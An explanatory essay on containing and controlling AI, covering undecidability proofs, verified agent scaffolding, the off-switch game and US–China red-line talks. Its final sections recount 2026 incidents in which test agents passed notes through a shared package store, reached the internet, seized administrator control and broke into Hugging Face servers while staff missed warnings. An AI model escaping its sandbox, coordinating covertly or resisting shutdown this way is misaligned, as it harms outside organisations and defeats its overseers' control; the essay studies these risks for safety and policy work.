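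The Max Planck Society's press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* made the 2021 paper's result sound broader than it is. Alfonseca and colleagues had called containment impossible in principle in their 2016 preprint, but they had already narrowed this to "total containment" in the published abstract. They also accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero.

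### What the proof leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the result covers arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers have also proved that far more complicated software, including an operating system, meets its specification.

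Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, which is why they assumed a machine that can run any program. CSER replies that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable system wouldn't need to run them. This reply is weaker for today's agents than for the hypothetical systems of 2021. A coding agent with a command line can write and run programs, so it comes close to meeting the assumption.

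A time limit helps more. The halting problem is unsolvable because a program may run forever, but an engineer can shut down her coding agent after eight hours whatever it is doing. Whether the agent will do something forbidden in that time is then computable, at least if she knows everything it will encounter. In principle she could find out by running an identical copy in isolation for eight hours, but she can't reproduce every web page and every colleague's reply, so she still can't predict everything the agent will do. The remaining obstacles are the cost and realism of the test, and no theorem rules out improving either.

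In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but they show that developers could build provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. However, developers do not build today's models from proven parts.

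A problem with no general solution can still be solved completely for a limited class of programs, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. A busy beaver is the program that does the most work before it stops, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues reported in 2021 that even the five-state case was unresolved, because nobody could prove whether about 40 programs ever stopped. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) resolved it with a computer-checked proof that decides whether each of 181,385,789 programs halts, and shows that the longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. The answer took decades to get. It was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, and five-state programs are tiny compared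 with any AI model.

Another, much simpler way around the theorem is to block every program that nobody has proved safe. Alfonseca and colleagues require a container to stop harmful programs and allow all others. A container that blocks everything meets the first requirement but fails the second. One that allows only programs with a proof of safety also never lets a harmful one through, provided the proofs are sound, but it blocks many harmless programs that nobody has managed to prove safe. The theorem rules out a container that avoids both missed dangers and false alarms, but not one whose only errors are false alarms. Such a container is less useful because of the harmless programs it blocks, a trade-off Lampson also faced.

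### Proving things about the box

A developer can also verify the container without making assumptions about the AI inside it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) did this for PocketFlow, a small piece of scaffolding for agents. They allow the model to request any action the scaffolding recognises, in any order and for any reason, and prove that the scaffolding will never carry out a request that breaks its policy.

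Suppose the company's policy allows its coding agent to write only to the billing folder. The agent may request a write to any file on the server, but the scaffolding performs the write only if the file is in that folder. The proof shows that an abstract model of the scaffolding obeys the policy whatever the agent requests, and that each step the real scaffolding can take corresponds to a permitted step in the abstract model. The policy therefore holds after any number of steps. A computer checked the whole proof, which doesn't become weaker as the agent becomes more intelligent.

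This is consistent with the result of Alfonseca and colleagues because the scaffolding only has to check whether a file is in a folder, which is easy, and never has to predict harm. But this also means the proof covers less than people want from containment. The agent could write a subtle flaw into the billing program, and the policy would allow it because the file is in the right place. Moon and Varshney say that truthfulness and deception are outside the scope of their method, so it would not stop an oracle from manipulating its user.

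The proof also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the scaffolding. The software and hardware beneath the verified layer have no such proof, and a bug in the operating system or the hardware could open another route. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let a program gain more authority than it should have and that existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed. They therefore recommend placing ordinary security barriers around the verified layer.

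### Yampolskiy's argument against full control

Containment restricts what a system can reach. Yampolskiy makes a broader claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is that people can't fully control advanced AI even if they are willing to give up some of its benefits. He distinguishes four kinds of control, and illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

| Kind of control | What the system does | What the car does |
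|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Follows the order literally | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Applies common sense to the order | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Works out what the person wants | Drives to a rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet |
| Delegated | Decides what is best for the person, without waiting for an order | Drives to a gym, because the passenger could use the exercise |

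The person has the most control at the top of the table and the least at the bottom. Under explicit control, people can be harmed by their own careless orders, and under delegated control the machine is in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both complete safety and complete control. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), which he wrote with Mario Brcic, adds that control is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices.

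He also argues that explicit control is impossible even in theory. A system ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. The logic is sound, but it shows only that no system can follow every conceivable order, which is also true of a soldier or a dog. It doesn't establish whether an engineer can reliably stop her coding agent.

Others have taken up Yampolskiy's categories without accepting that the problem is hopeless. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets aside explicit and delegated control because of the problems he identified. It defines loss of control as a failure of the two kinds in between, which happens when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Researchers can investigate such failures by experiment, but no experiment could establish "full" control. Chin and colleagues treat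 control as a matter of degree and give the example of a schoolteacher, who can be in control without deciding everything each pupil does.

Some would object that stronger control makes AI less useful. Li and colleagues concede that it may cause systems to refuse harmless requests or interrupt people unnecessarily, and that somebody has to decide who may override a system. They still think these drawbacks may be unavoidable, because control is the last defence when alignment fails.

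Yampolskiy's conclusion is therefore literally correct, since nobody fully controls any complicated machine. How much it matters depends on how much harm a single failure could do. A small failure rate is acceptable in billing software but might not be in a system that could cause irreversible harm, which is his worst case.

### Would a machine leave its off switch alone?

If nobody can predict everything a machine will do, people will at least want to be able to turn it off. But a machine pursuing almost any goal has an incentive to prevent this because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, looks for conditions under which this incentive disappears.

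In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure of U, which may be positive or negative. It has three options. It can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means telling the human its plan and waiting. A fully rational human will let it go ahead if U is positive and switch it off if U is negative, so deferring is worth U or 0, whichever is greater. On average, this is never worse than the robot's best choice on its own:

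E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever looks better in advance. Deferring has the higher value because the human chooses after learning whether the action is good, while the robot would have to choose beforehand.

For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot defers, the human blocks the action if it is bad, so the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot should therefore leave the off switch alone, even though it thinks its action is probably good.

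The gain depends on the robot's doubt. If it is certain that U is +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, and the human's decision adds nothing. The gain also depends on the human's judgement. Suppose she makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, deferring is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which is less than 4 once she is wrong more than a third of the time. The more confident the robot is, the less human error it takes to make the off switch a nuisance:

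| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a reliable human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern with a more realistic model of error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. They also give a case where deferring would be wrong, in which a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

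Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants chooses worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of available actions, which is discouraging for general-purpose agents because they have a great many.

The game also consists of only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the human and the machine each know things the other doesn't. The machine may then have a reason not to defer, and giving the human better information can sometimes make the machine defer less.

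The largest assumption is that the robot's goal is to benefit the human. Developers cannot prove that a trained model has this goal, so experiments are needed to find out whether current models resist shutdown. The game shows that accepting an off switch can be rational for a machine built in a certain way, but this result does not replace a switch that works without the machine's cooperation.

### Contained by what, and until when?

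Confinement is a constraint that someone imposes on a program while it runs. As Lampson remarked in 1973, it is "not an intrinsic property of a program". The same is true of AI, so whether a system is uncontainable depends on the system, the container and the time.

A server that holds an agent one day can fail to hold it the next if a gap opens in the firewall. Containment can also fail over time even if nobody alters the agent or the container. A server with the Copy Fail flaw could hold an agent that didn't know about the flaw, but might have failed to hold the same agent once a description of the flaw appeared online. A container can also become inadequate when the company replaces the model inside it with a more capable one.

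A law that banned "uncontainable AI" would be incomplete, because nearly every system can be contained by some containers but not others. The law would have to specify the container, including which tools the system may use and which people it may talk to. It could then require a developer to show that a particular system stays within a particular boundary, and to show it again whenever the model, its permissions or the known flaws in the surrounding software change. A developer that published the model for anyone to download could no longer show this, because each user would choose a different container.

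Such a law is possible despite the undecidability result. The result means that no regulator will ever have a general test that correctly sorts all AI systems into safe and unsafe, but a regulator doesn't need one if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer and forbids any system not proven safe. Under this rule, some harmless systems would wait for approval or never receive it. Legislators could avoid this by permitting every system until someone proves it dangerous, but then some dangerous systems would run before anyone had the proof.

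## Why do some policymakers want a red line here, and why do others object?

Chinese and Western scientists proposed putting the burden of proof on developers in March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Beijing. They set out five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross them:

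- Replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
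- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

For the five red lines, the scientists chose abilities and actions through which people could lose control, rather than "uncontrollable AI" as such, because these are easier to test for than the loss of control itself. The other four lines depend on the one against deception, since a system that can fool its testers could pass every test for copying itself or hacking.

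For enforcement, the scientists proposed that governments register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and adopt common requirements. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether its rules passed an international audit. This would give each government a selfish reason to police its own companies, but it would require an auditor that rival governments trust, and the scientists did not name one.

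### From Beijing to the United Nations

Eighteen months later, a much wider group launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly session that opened in September 2025. It has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, as did Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are clear, verifiable and robustly enforced.

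The Global Call endorses no particular red line. It gives only examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably made it easier to collect signatures from people who disagree about the details, but it postponed the hardest task, which is agreeing on the definitions.

Some of that work began at the Athens Roundtable, a conference series on AI and the rule of law, which met in London on 4 December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks nobody should ever permit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records ideas that gained notable support there, though not full agreement. For loss of control, participants discussed three bans:

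- AI systems could not update their own weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, while they run.
- Advanced models could not have direct access to the hardware that hosts them, or deal with large financial or cloud-computing services.
- Models could not use hidden codes to coordinate with each other or with unauthorised people.

The second ban would have covered the coding agent that rented a server and ran a copy of itself for three days. It would also rule out useful work, such as managing a company's cloud servers. Participants warned that a capable model might evade such a ban by finding a flaw in the system that hosts it or by persuading a person to act on its behalf.

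At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He proposed measures to reduce the risk, including laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but did not name a limit at which developers would have to stop. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against the development of superintelligence and chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, but they do establish that Chinese officials have raised the subject for years. In 2023 the country's UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

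### What the United States and China have agreed

The Athens participants considered coordination between the United States and China a precondition for any universal red line on loss of control. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they included a dialogue on AI in their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September.

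China's foreign ministry lists the results of the visit in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Under the seventh, the two countries would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced the same measures but called the technology "super intelligence" (SI). This is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, so an agreement about "SI" may not concern such systems at all.

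Neither the US nor China agreed to forbid anything. During the visit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit overall, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

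Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that the US and Chinese governments should be able to alert each other quickly to serious incidents involving their AI models. But nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

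Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American company and starts probing computers in Shanghai. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States. A prompt warning could keep them from treating it as a hostile act, but the Americans could send one only if they had noticed the escape and judged it serious enough to report. The two governments therefore need a threshold for reporting escapes even if they never agree on a red line.

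Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That day he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

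Bessent reported the most specific result. He told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a limit on how armed forces use AI. An agent that escaped from a company's servers would not violate it, and neither would a military system that ignored an order to stop after a person had launched the operation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, about two weeks before the Global Call's deadline.

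### The arguments for a limit

Most safety rules improve after accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the faulty part and regulators order airlines to replace it. This works only if people can still act after the accident, and in the worst losses of control over AI they could not. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Global Call, warns that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes".

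This argument is strong for permanent losses of control and weaker for the rest. People eventually contained the system in eight of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues examined. However, people may not be able to tell at the start whether an event will be recoverable, so there is a reason for the line to cover some events that turn out to be minor. Supporters can also point out that governments could relax a limit that proved too strict, but could not reverse a permanent loss of control. A strict limit can also do permanent harm, though. For example, if it delays a medical discovery by five years, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived.

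A second argument is that rivals share the danger. The Global Call campaign describes red lines as the minimum that states can agree on, because even hostile governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. A government also gives up little of military value by renouncing an uncontrollable AI system, because it can't aim the system as it could a nuclear missile.

But a government is unlikely to deliberately build an uncontrollable system. It would build a more capable one and accept some chance of losing control. The country that builds it would get most of the advantage, while every country would bear the risk. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because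 they value AI for competition.

Supporters also argue that a limit is easier to keep if governments agree on it before companies and armies depend on what it forbids. Governments did this in 1995, when they adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. IDAIS wanted tests for its red lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them.

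The Athens discussions suggest that the time to set one of those lines early has passed. Participants noted that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on the practice would now be contentious. This supports the claim that early limits are easier to agree on, but it also shows why they are hard to write. A few years ago, people knew less about which uses of AI in research would prove routine and which would prove dangerous.

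### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states may restrain each other even without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state that had sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state.
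2. A state that lost control of one could endanger every other state.
3. Rivals would lose in both cases, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
4. They also have the means. They could spy on the project, secretly corrupt a training run, or attack the data centre or its power supply.
5. Each state can foresee this, so none has much to gain from a reckless attempt.

They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which either side would be destroyed in return if it launched a nuclear attack.

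The argument is attractive because it relies on fear instead of trust, but deterrence needs a clear line at least as much as a treaty does, because each state has to know what would provoke an attack. Unlike a missile launch, which is sudden and visible to satellites, progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and much of it consists of ideas and software inside a company. A rival might therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Destroying a data centre also has less effect if copies of the model exist elsewhere.

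Sabotage would make LaRoche's worry about misunderstandings worse. If a training run failed because of an ordinary software fault, the developer's government might suspect an attack. If a rival had caused the fault, the rival would have strong reason to deny it. A working incident channel would help with mistaken suspicions but not with false denials. The deterrence argument explains why governments might want a shared limit, but they would still have to define it, and the threat of sabotage makes mistakes about where it lies more dangerous.

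### Is misuse more urgent?

Some objectors would rather put time and political effort into stopping people from misusing AI. Criminals and hostile states already use AI in cyberattacks, whereas no one has ever permanently lost control of an AI system. Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen meeting fit this view. He described some Chinese models as "dangerous" because attackers were using them, and thought the best defence was for American companies to have a technological lead.

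It is reasonable to object that misuse causes more harm today, but some remedies for misuse don't work for loss of control. The Department of Justice can deter a hacker by threatening prison. If an agent acts against its operators' wishes, prosecutors can only pursue the operators, and only afterward. The threat of prosecution may make companies more careful, but it can't stop an agent that is already running.

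Misuse and loss of control also overlap. A criminal could release an agent with instructions to copy itself and then be unable to stop it. Some measures would help with both problems, including tests before release, records of what agents do, and quick warnings between governments. IDAIS put both in one list, so a government does not have to choose between them, although a regulator with few staff still has to decide which tests to run first.

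### Would a limit slow only one side?

Trump said in late September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown that month but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk, ABC News reports.

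A simple model with invented numbers shows when this objection holds. Two countries each decide whether to press ahead with a risky AI system or hold back. A country that presses ahead alone gains 10, and its rival loses 10. Each country that presses ahead also creates a 5% chance of a disaster in which both countries lose 100.

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −15; B: +5 |
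| A presses ahead | A: +5; B: −15 | A: −9.75; B: −9.75 |

A does better by pressing ahead whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets +5 instead of 0, and if B presses ahead, A gets −9.75 instead of −15. The same is true for B, so both press ahead and end up worse off than if both had held back. The objection is right that holding back alone is a bad choice here, but this is a reason to reject a one-sided limit and to support one that binds both countries.

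The result depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of disaster is 15% instead of 5%, a country that presses ahead alone can expect to lose 5, and holding back is better whatever its rival does. Each government would stop without any agreement if it believed the estimate. Much of the disagreement about a red line is therefore about probability, and the analysts who spoke to ABC News differed on how likely a catastrophe is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, slowed his company's AI development in September, saying that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness.

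The model also assumes that a country can tell whether its rival has held back. If it can't, it has reason to fear that the rival is pressing ahead in secret, and the agreement may collapse even though both countries would prefer to keep it. A reply to this objection therefore has to include a way to check compliance.

### Who benefits from the warnings?

*Is AI really getting out of control?*, a September 2026 commentary from Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, raises the concern that warnings can entrench the leading companies. The cost of complying with safety rules could have this effect, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford a large testing department and a new competitor may not be able to. Rules against uncontainable systems would also heavily burden developers that publish their models for anyone to download. Warnings can serve as advertising,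 because they imply that a company's product is extraordinarily powerful.

Senior OpenAI and Anthropic staff signed the Global Call, which is consistent with both this suspicion and sincere worry. Most of the prominent signatories do not work for leading AI companies. The design of the rule matters more than anyone's motives. IDAIS proposed registration only above certain levels of computing power or capability, which would exempt most small developers and affect the leaders first. Legislators could further reduce the leaders' advantage by having public bodies pay for or carry out the tests.

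### Should the talks stay modest?

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued in July 2026 that talks between the United States and China should stay technical and modest. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information and warns that distrust could hinder progress. The distrust is considerable, and PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the Washington summit that each country sees the other as the problem.

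This objection is mostly about the order of events. Engineers can compare methods for testing models without agreeing on what to forbid, and a failed attempt at a grand treaty might end these smaller exchanges too. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for the two governments to develop "a habit of talking".

The November agenda was close to what this approach recommends. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But modest talks soon raise the question of definition, because engineers who compare tests will want to know which results should worry them, and officials who staff an incident channel will need to know when to use it. A reporting threshold seems a sensible place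 to start because it is a smaller commitment than a ban, though the risk is that AI capabilities will grow faster than trust between the two sides.

### Is ordinary safety engineering enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI needs exceptional rules. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that people will have time to adapt. They expect companies to keep control through familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the principle of least privilege. They argue that a system that dangerously misreads its instructions would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

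Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They worry that drastic limits on who may develop AI would concentrate power in a few hands and leave society more fragile.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account depends on companies giving AI systems more access only as the systems prove reliable. Commercial pressure works against this, as Anthropic's change of mind about Claude's access suggests. The British tests on the live internet also show that competent engineers can give an agent too much access. Both cases suggest that companies will not always apply the familiar methods in time. Neither refutes the account, since better engineering could have prevented both problems and nobody lost control permanently.

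Safety engineering and red lines are also compatible. Nuclear reactor operators rely on inspections, backups and training, but they must also shut the reactor down at fixed limits, even if the electricity is badly needed. A similar limit for AI would be one more safeguard. The remaining disagreement is about whether people would have time to recover once the other safeguards had failed. Resilience may be the better priority if they would, but a fixed limit is justified despite its drawbacks if they might not.

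### Agreement on words but not on cases

"Uncontrollable AI" comes closest to meeting the World Economic Forum group's standard that a red line should cover something obviously unacceptable. Xi wants AI to always be under human control, Bessent wants human judgment to be in command, and few politicians, if any, want the opposite.

Lack of clarity is a bigger problem. The two governments have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents but have not publicly defined the term. Many cases fall between one disobeyed instruction and a runaway copy of an AI system, and general statements about human control do not specify which of them should lead to a warning or a shutdown.

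Universality may be even harder to achieve. The Athens participants expected governments and companies to invoke national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough, arguing that everyone benefits if their side wins the race. Exempting armed forces would leave out some of the systems that could do the most damage if people lost control of them. The Chinese and US governments also disagree about who should set universal rules. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that the United Nations should be the main channel, whereas Trump opposes global regulation.

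### Two lines that are easier to state

One alternative is to ban developing superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, published a statement calling for a ban until superintelligence has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would write a ban into law.

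The idea is easy to explain, and it would stop development before the most dangerous systems existed. But a developer may not know how capable a model is until after training it, so regulators would need an earlier sign, such as the amount of computing power used. The Athens participants pointed out that this sign becomes less reliable as developers learn to reach the same abilities with less computing power. The Future of Life Institute's version also brings back the original problem, because scientists would have to agree on what "controllably" means before anyone could lift the ban. The ban also would not apply to a less capable system that spread beyond anyone's control.

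A ban on AI that builds better AI would address one way capabilities could grow faster than people can oversee them. If each system helped design a more capable successor, a company might develop several generations before its own safety staff, let alone a regulator, had finished testing the first.

It is hard to decide how much AI help with building AI should be prohibited. AI systems can suggest experiments, write training software and check results while people make the final decisions. IDAIS would allow an AI to improve itself with explicit human approval and assistance, but an engineer could satisfy a weak version of that condition by routinely approving changes without examining them. The Athens proposal to ban systems from updating their own weights while running is easier to check. However, it would prohibit harmless programs that learn as they run, such as some spam filters, and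 it would permit an AI to design a new model for people to train.

These cases show how the three lines differ:

| Case | Red line on uncontrollable AI | Ban on superintelligence | Ban on AI that builds better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent of ordinary ability copies itself to thousands of machines and nobody can remove it | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A system far beyond human ability reliably stops when told to | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if people built it |
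| An AI designs a more capable successor while engineers supervise and can halt the work | Allowed | Allowed until the successor is superintelligent | Forbidden |
| A city gradually becomes unable to manage without an obedient AI system | Depends on the definition | Allowed | Allowed |

In the second and third cases, the two substitutes would apply while people still had control, earlier than a line on uncontrollable AI would. They would miss the first case because copying requires neither superintelligence nor a better successor. IDAIS addressed this gap in 2024 with a single red line that covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

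## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

Until the summer of 2026, people arguing about a red line on uncontrollable AI relied mostly on hypothetical cases. In July and August of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations or people during tests.

Most of these incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, which measure how much a model could help an attacker. In a typical test, an agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that would block an attack to see the most the model can do, so the boundary around the test is the main protection for everyone else.

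### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In spring 2026 many of these had no internet access, but the agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network. Many agents shared this store, which could reach the internet to fetch packages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May, before the cybersecurity tests that made it famous. According to the accompanying technical report, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that required online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May, another agent, which lacked a file of protein data, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write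 their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them shared login details.

By 26 May, agents had used information in the notes to help find a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. A month later, agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release.

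| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, one OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | Responders found the message board and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service |
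| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its tests the day before |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed passwords and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | Had turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
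| 20 July | Could no longer start new ExploitGym runs | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion |

Hugging Face is an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents reasoned that it might hold material about their test. On 11 July, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Starting from that server, the agents gained administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

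### Missed chances at OpenAI

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. The leaders who handled the July incident did not receive this information in a form that made its importance clear.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This looks like a worse lapse than the one in May, because the responders already understood much of what was happening.

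On 5 July, after Artifactory had failed under the agents' activity, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They opened a security incident, blocked the flaw and cancelled the agents' login details. Replacing Artifactory with a new copy also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then treated the problem as fixed and resumed its tests on 7 July, although the agents had the same tendencies and many of the same unsolvable tasks. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

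OpenAI admits that it should have responded sooner to some early signs, and it has since drawn up rules for escalating such signs. A threshold agreed in advance could have helped. If staff had been required to stop any run in which an agent reached the internet without permission, they would have had to act in late May, about six weeks before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers.

### How two companies found they had the same incident

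Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system that uses a language model to pick out serious signals from routine security data. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, but not which model they ran on or who was behind them. It reported the case to the police. The company counted about 17,600 actions by the agents in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

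OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of login details connected with Artifactory. The alert came 68 days after the first message between agents, and initially nothing linked it to Hugging Face.

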